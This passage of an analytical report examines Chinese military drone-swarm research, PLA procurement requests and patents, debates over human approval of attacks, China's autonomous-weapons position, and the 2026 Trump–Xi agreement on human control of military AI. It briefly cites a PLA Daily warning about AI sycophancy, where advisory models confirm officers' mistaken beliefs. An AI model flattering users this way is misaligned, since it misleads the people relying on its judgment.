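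The number of notices rose 20%, from 1,039 in May–December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, and their value rose 12.5%. McFaul and colleagues left out the first four months of each year because some 2023 records were missing. They also had no access to classified contracts, which probably cover the most sensitive weapons.

Award notices identify the seller, while requests for proposals describe what the buyer wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 PLA requests from 2023 and 2024. One was for a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a system that could coordinate autonomous machines and support deep reinforcement learning, the technique used in many recent papers on swarm combat.

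The request for 80 assets fits a longer sequence. Since at least 2020, the PLA has discussed using AI to let one command node coordinate dozens of drones, according to *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a report from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. In 2021 the PLA identified swarms as an area where it could overtake the United States despite being behind in drones generally. The request followed in 2023 or 2024, and the claims of one operator for 96 drones and one soldier for more than 200 came in 2026. No public evidence shows that the request led to either system, and "airborne assets" could include crewed aircraft. But the sequence is better evidence of a military requirement than any of the filings.

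Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which Probasco and colleagues take as a sign of experimentation. They found no requests for major weapons systems. They left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to a later study, so the absence of swarm weapons from this one is weak evidence that none were requested. The requests are no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check them.

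A request doesn't guarantee a product, either. In November 2024 the PLA sought AI-powered robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had supplied them, according to its report as published in the Taipei Times (2025).

Some requests may be impossible to fulfil. The blog's summary of Chin's article mentions a plan for an uncrewed ground vehicle that would rupture people's eardrums with a 400-decibel sound. Bresnick cautioned that such documents are meant to find out whether any company can deliver the product for production at scale. No company could deliver this one, because every 10 decibels multiplies a sound's intensity by ten, and a 400-decibel sound would carry about 26 times the Sun's total power output through each square metre. Unless someone copied the figure wrongly, whoever wrote the request hadn't checked whether the weapon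 was physically possible.

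## How much freedom from human control do the filings and PLA writings seek?

The word "autonomy" can refer to flying without a pilot, coordinating without a central controller, or choosing and attacking targets without a person's approval. A machine can do some of these without the others. The drones in a typical light show fly themselves but don't coordinate with each other. Israel's Harpy, which China bought in the 1990s, can search for an enemy radar and dive into it without a person's approval, but it works alone. A swarm could coordinate well and still need a person to approve every attack.

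Most of the legal and ethical debate is about attack decisions. A US Defense Department directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The Harpy meets that definition, but a swarm of 200 drones does not if a person has to approve each target.

### What the filings automate

Of the 160 military-linked filings in the CASI survey, 101 (63%) cover command and coordination or navigation. A method for keeping drones in formation works the same way whether or not a person approves any attack.

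Some filings also automate the choice of target. The method in the granted patent on ground targets calculates which drone should take which target. Beihang's 2019 wolf-pack application does not include a person's approval among its main steps, which run from estimating threats to surrounding the targets. In Beihang's 2026 application on interception, a defender heads for its attacker once it calculates that it will win.

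The simulations used to test such methods can end before any attack. In the wolf-inspired simulation by Chi and colleagues, the drones win by getting within range of the enemy, without having to fire. An engineer building a real version could add a human approval step at that point without changing the rest of the method, or leave it out.

Human supervision is not one of Stewart's nine categories, so her totals don't show how many filings mention an operator. Even a full count would be hard to interpret, because inventors have a legal reason to leave the operator out. A competitor generally infringes a patent only by using every element of a claim. If a university claimed a method that included an operator's approval as a step, a manufacturer could avoid infringing by skipping that step. A filing that doesn't mention a person is therefore weak evidence that its inventors want drones to attack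 without approval. A claim that requires approval would be better evidence that its inventors want a person to approve attacks, since they would have given up some protection to include it.

China's public demonstrations include an operator. CETC claims that one person can control 96 drones, which implies that the drones mostly fly and coordinate by themselves, because nobody can steer that many at once. It is unclear from the claim whether the operator approves each attack.

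### Why a commander might want less human control

Jamming is the most practical reason to let drones attack without an operator's approval. An operator can approve an attack only while the radio link works, so if a jammer cuts the link, a drone that needs approval has to wait or return. A drone that can attack without approval can continue. A compromise is to approve a list of targets before launch and let the drones attack only those. That would work for a bridge, but less well for a missile launcher, which may have driven away by the time the drones arrive.

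The speed of human approval matters more as swarms grow. If an operator needed ten seconds to study a picture and approve a target, approving 96 targets would take 16 minutes. If 48 drones reached their targets three seconds apart, the interval at which CETC's vehicle launches them, the last would have to circle for about five and a half minutes before the operator got to it.

Defenders have even less time. In the Wall Street Journal's leading example, a person who approved all five interceptions during the 5.3-second battle would have had about a second for each. A sailor might also react too slowly to an incoming missile, so the American Phalanx gun, which entered service on warships in 1980, can fire automatically.

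Another reason is doubt about the PLA's own people. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and PLA writers call the effects of the long peace since then "peace disease". Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) use the phrase as the title of a study of whether the PLA is ready for battle. FPRI (2025), an American think tank, argues that China has turned to AI, in the form of detailed wargames and predictive models, as a substitute for the combat experience its officers lack.

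If a wargame's designers misjudge how an enemy would behave, however, officers and software trained on its simulated battles will learn the mistake. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* describes simulation as a way both to train inexperienced troops and to produce data for an eventual "command brain", but lists a lack of trustworthy data among the main obstacles. It places AI-enabled command far in the future, well after uncrewed vehicles.

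The PLA has also lost many of its most senior officers. On 24 January 2026, the day Chin's article appeared online, China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Only one of the six members Xi Jinping appointed to the commission in 2022 now remains.

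Lim argues that Xi doesn't fully trust the army's competence, that this explains both the purges and the PLA's enthusiasm for AI, and that Xi hopes machines can compensate for the commanders. This is plausible, but the PLA was funding swarm research by 2016, long before the latest purges, so distrust of the generals removed in them can't explain how the work began.

### What the PLA's newspaper tells commanders

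The PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, has consistently maintained that people should make the final decisions. Millennium Post's *'AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield'* (2025) describes a January 2025 article in the newspaper that recommended that human commanders make plans and AI carry them out under human oversight. The article argued that AI lacks self-awareness and originality. According to Lim, other articles argue that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibilities of war.

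PLA writers differ on how much control humans should keep. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a study from a Japanese defence ministry institute, found that writers expected "human-machine collaborative decision making" to become normal. AI would itself take command and make decisions, rather than only carry out a person's plan, and officers and machines would compensate for each other's weaknesses.

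Even the more cautious formula leaves open how much a swarm may decide. If the plan is to destroy the air defences in a certain valley, a swarm that carries it out might choose every individual target. An October 2024 article by Chinese theorists on algorithm-driven war is similarly ambiguous, since algorithms could drive a war by advising officers or by replacing them.

The PLA Daily also uses three terms common in Western debates. With a human "in the loop", the machine can't attack until a person approves. With a human "on the loop", it can attack unless a person stops it. With a human "out of the loop", it can attack without a person approving or being able to stop it. Lim reports that the newspaper describes commanders as delegating limited autonomy while keeping the authority to intervene, which would allow the first two arrangements.

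Lim measured how often the newspaper makes this point by searching the full text of more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. The newspaper printed 45 articles in 2018 that explicitly left the final decision to a human commander when AI was involved, and 153 in 2025. The number of articles about AI in general also rose, from 967 to 2,513. If all the articles on commanders' authority are among those on AI, their share of the AI articles rose from 4.7% to 6.1%.

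That is a modest increase, and articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period. The newspaper has kept repeating its position as its interest in AI has grown, but has made it only slightly more prominent. Lim searched for keywords and nearby phrases, so the search would miss an article that made the point in unusual words. Lim also cautions that an official newspaper shows what the institution has authorised, not what officers believe.

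The newspaper has also warned about AI that advises commanders. Liu reports in the South China Morning Post that one article called AI sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give answers that users want to hear, a "severe threat" to military operations. An officer who is sure that an enemy column is a decoy might ask such a system whether that is right and get a confident yes. Keeping a person in charge does little to prevent errors if the system only repeats that person's mistakes.

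Crewed-uncrewed teaming would fit the newspaper's position better than a swarm sent far away. A pilot flying near the drones has a short radio link to them, which is harder to jam, and can approve attacks from the cockpit. The PLA values both approaches, according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's April 2025 study, so it has not committed to distant swarms, which make human approval harder.

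### An army that asks first

A Communist Party committee in each PLA unit oversees major decisions, and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar. In 2026 the PLA Daily began printing complaints about how slowly an army run this way can react. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) counts at least four articles since 30 July on giving frontline commanders more freedom.

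The July article called for dispersed units to decide for themselves when they receive no real-time orders, while still carrying out their superior's intent. In October, Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin wrote that troops in recent wars had missed opportunities because they had to seek approval "level by level". They proposed that a unit's authority widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again afterwards. They also pointed out that large headquarters are easy to find and destroy, and that a unit that already has authority can keep fighting without a headquarters.

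On 2 November, two air force researchers, Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu, discussed Ukraine's Delta system, which gives frontline units shared information on targets. They argued that time has become "a scarcer tactical resource than firepower" and wrote that Ukrainian troops can strike without further approval if a target is inside their assigned area and a superior has delegated the authority in advance.

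The same rule could apply to a swarm. An officer could draw a box on a map, name the types of target the drones may attack inside it, and set a time when the permission ends. The officer would have made a real decision, but about a category of targets rather than any particular vehicle. How much control the officer had would depend on how large the box is, how long the permission lasts and how well the drones can tell one vehicle from another.

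These articles are about officers, not machines, and they don't propose giving up central command. Shi and Zhao insist that strategic and campaign-level operations stay centralised. Four articles in under four months are few compared with the 153 in 2025 that affirmed a commander's authority over AI. The two positions are compatible, because a captain who can strike without asking is still a human commander.

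According to DroneXL, US analysts doubt that the party will let officers make their own decisions. The party might still trust drones more than officers, because a drone follows its program and has no political ambitions, and headquarters can write the rules for a thousand drones at once. A leader who distrusts junior officers might therefore accept autonomous swarms as a way to keep decisions at the top. Lim's account of Xi's hopes for AI fits this possibility better than the idea that central control and autonomous weapons can't coexist.

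### China's position on autonomous weapons

At United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous ones, but not on developing them. It defined them narrowly, as weapons that are lethal, operate without human intervention or control during the whole task, can't be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

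In a 2022 working paper, China used the same characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It said acceptable ones may be highly autonomous but stay under human control, comply with the laws of war and can be suspended by a person at any time. The table applies the American and Chinese definitions to three hypothetical swarms, assuming that a weapon must have all five characteristics to meet the Chinese one.

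| Design of the swarm | Autonomous under the US definition? | Unacceptable under China's? |
|---|---|---|
| An operator approves each target | No | No |
| The drones choose targets, but an operator can stop them | Yes | No |
| The drones choose targets inside a set area, and nobody can recall them | Yes | Only if they also attack indiscriminately and learn beyond expectations |

Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five characteristics, since it would be as likely to kill their own troops as the enemy's. The Chinese position therefore rules out very little that an engineer would propose. It would allow every method in the filings, unchanged, if someone added a reliable way to stop the drones. The American directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons either, but it requires senior officials to review many of them before development and again before use.

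A stop command is also hardest to guarantee when communications fail, which is the situation Chinese engineers are designing for. If the drones can finish a mission "even with zero signal", as CETC's engineers claim, an operator may have no way to suspend it. The designers could make the drones abandon an attack when they lose contact, but an enemy could then defeat the swarm by jamming it.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026

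President Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

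Bessent described the agreement in two ways: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Only the first would clearly cover a single drone attacking a single truck. Bessent later returned to the narrower version, saying that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

Neither version would necessarily affect how a swarm chooses its targets. If a general orders an attack and the drones then pick what to hit, a human was involved in launching it. A rule requiring a person to approve each target would be much stricter, and Bessent's account does not describe one.

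The Chinese government said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported in November that no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. There is no public definition of a major action, or of what a person must do to count as involved.

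In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower but clearer agreement, affirming that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are few, and both countries already had strong reasons to control them tightly. Small drones are much more numerous, and a single software setting may determine whether one waits for approval. An inspector could not check that setting by examining the drone from the outside, and the owner could change it after the inspection.

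In September 2026, China and the United States also agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If a Chinese drone attacked a ship without orders, China could use such a channel to say it was an accident, though the United States would still have to decide whether to believe it.

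### Swarms that fail and swarms that surprise

Chin's article warns that the swarms might not work in a war, or might act in ways their commanders don't understand.

Much of the work exists only in simulation, so these systems may well fail in practice. FPRI notes that even the PLA Daily has acknowledged autonomous decision-making may struggle in fast-changing combat, where human intuition and adaptability matter. The danger is greatest for an army that adopts AI to make up for inexperience, because its officers may be the least able to recognise a bad decision or take over when the software fails.

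Drones running the same software could also all make the same mistake at once, which human pilots are unlikely to do. Suppose a program wrongly identifies one civilian vehicle in 200 as a military target. If each of 96 drones scans 50 civilian vehicles, the swarm will make about 24 such errors. If a common type of lorry resembles a missile launcher, several drones may attack lorries of that type.

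The other danger is that emergent coordination and learned tactics can be hard for a commander to follow, even if the swarm works as its designers intended. The commander may see 30 drones turn towards a village and not know whether they have found a target, are avoiding a threat or have made a mistake. A drone that starts its attack 300 metres away at 30 metres per second arrives in ten seconds. In that time, an operator who is supposed to be "on the loop" must notice the problem, work out which of 96 drones is wrong and stop it.

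If a swarm unexpectedly crosses a border, an opponent also cannot know that nobody ordered it to, and may respond as if somebody had. Commanders could lower this risk by confining the drones to a small area or requiring approval for each attack. Both measures would make the swarm slower or easier to evade, and requiring approval would also make it depend on the radio links that its designers are trying to do without.
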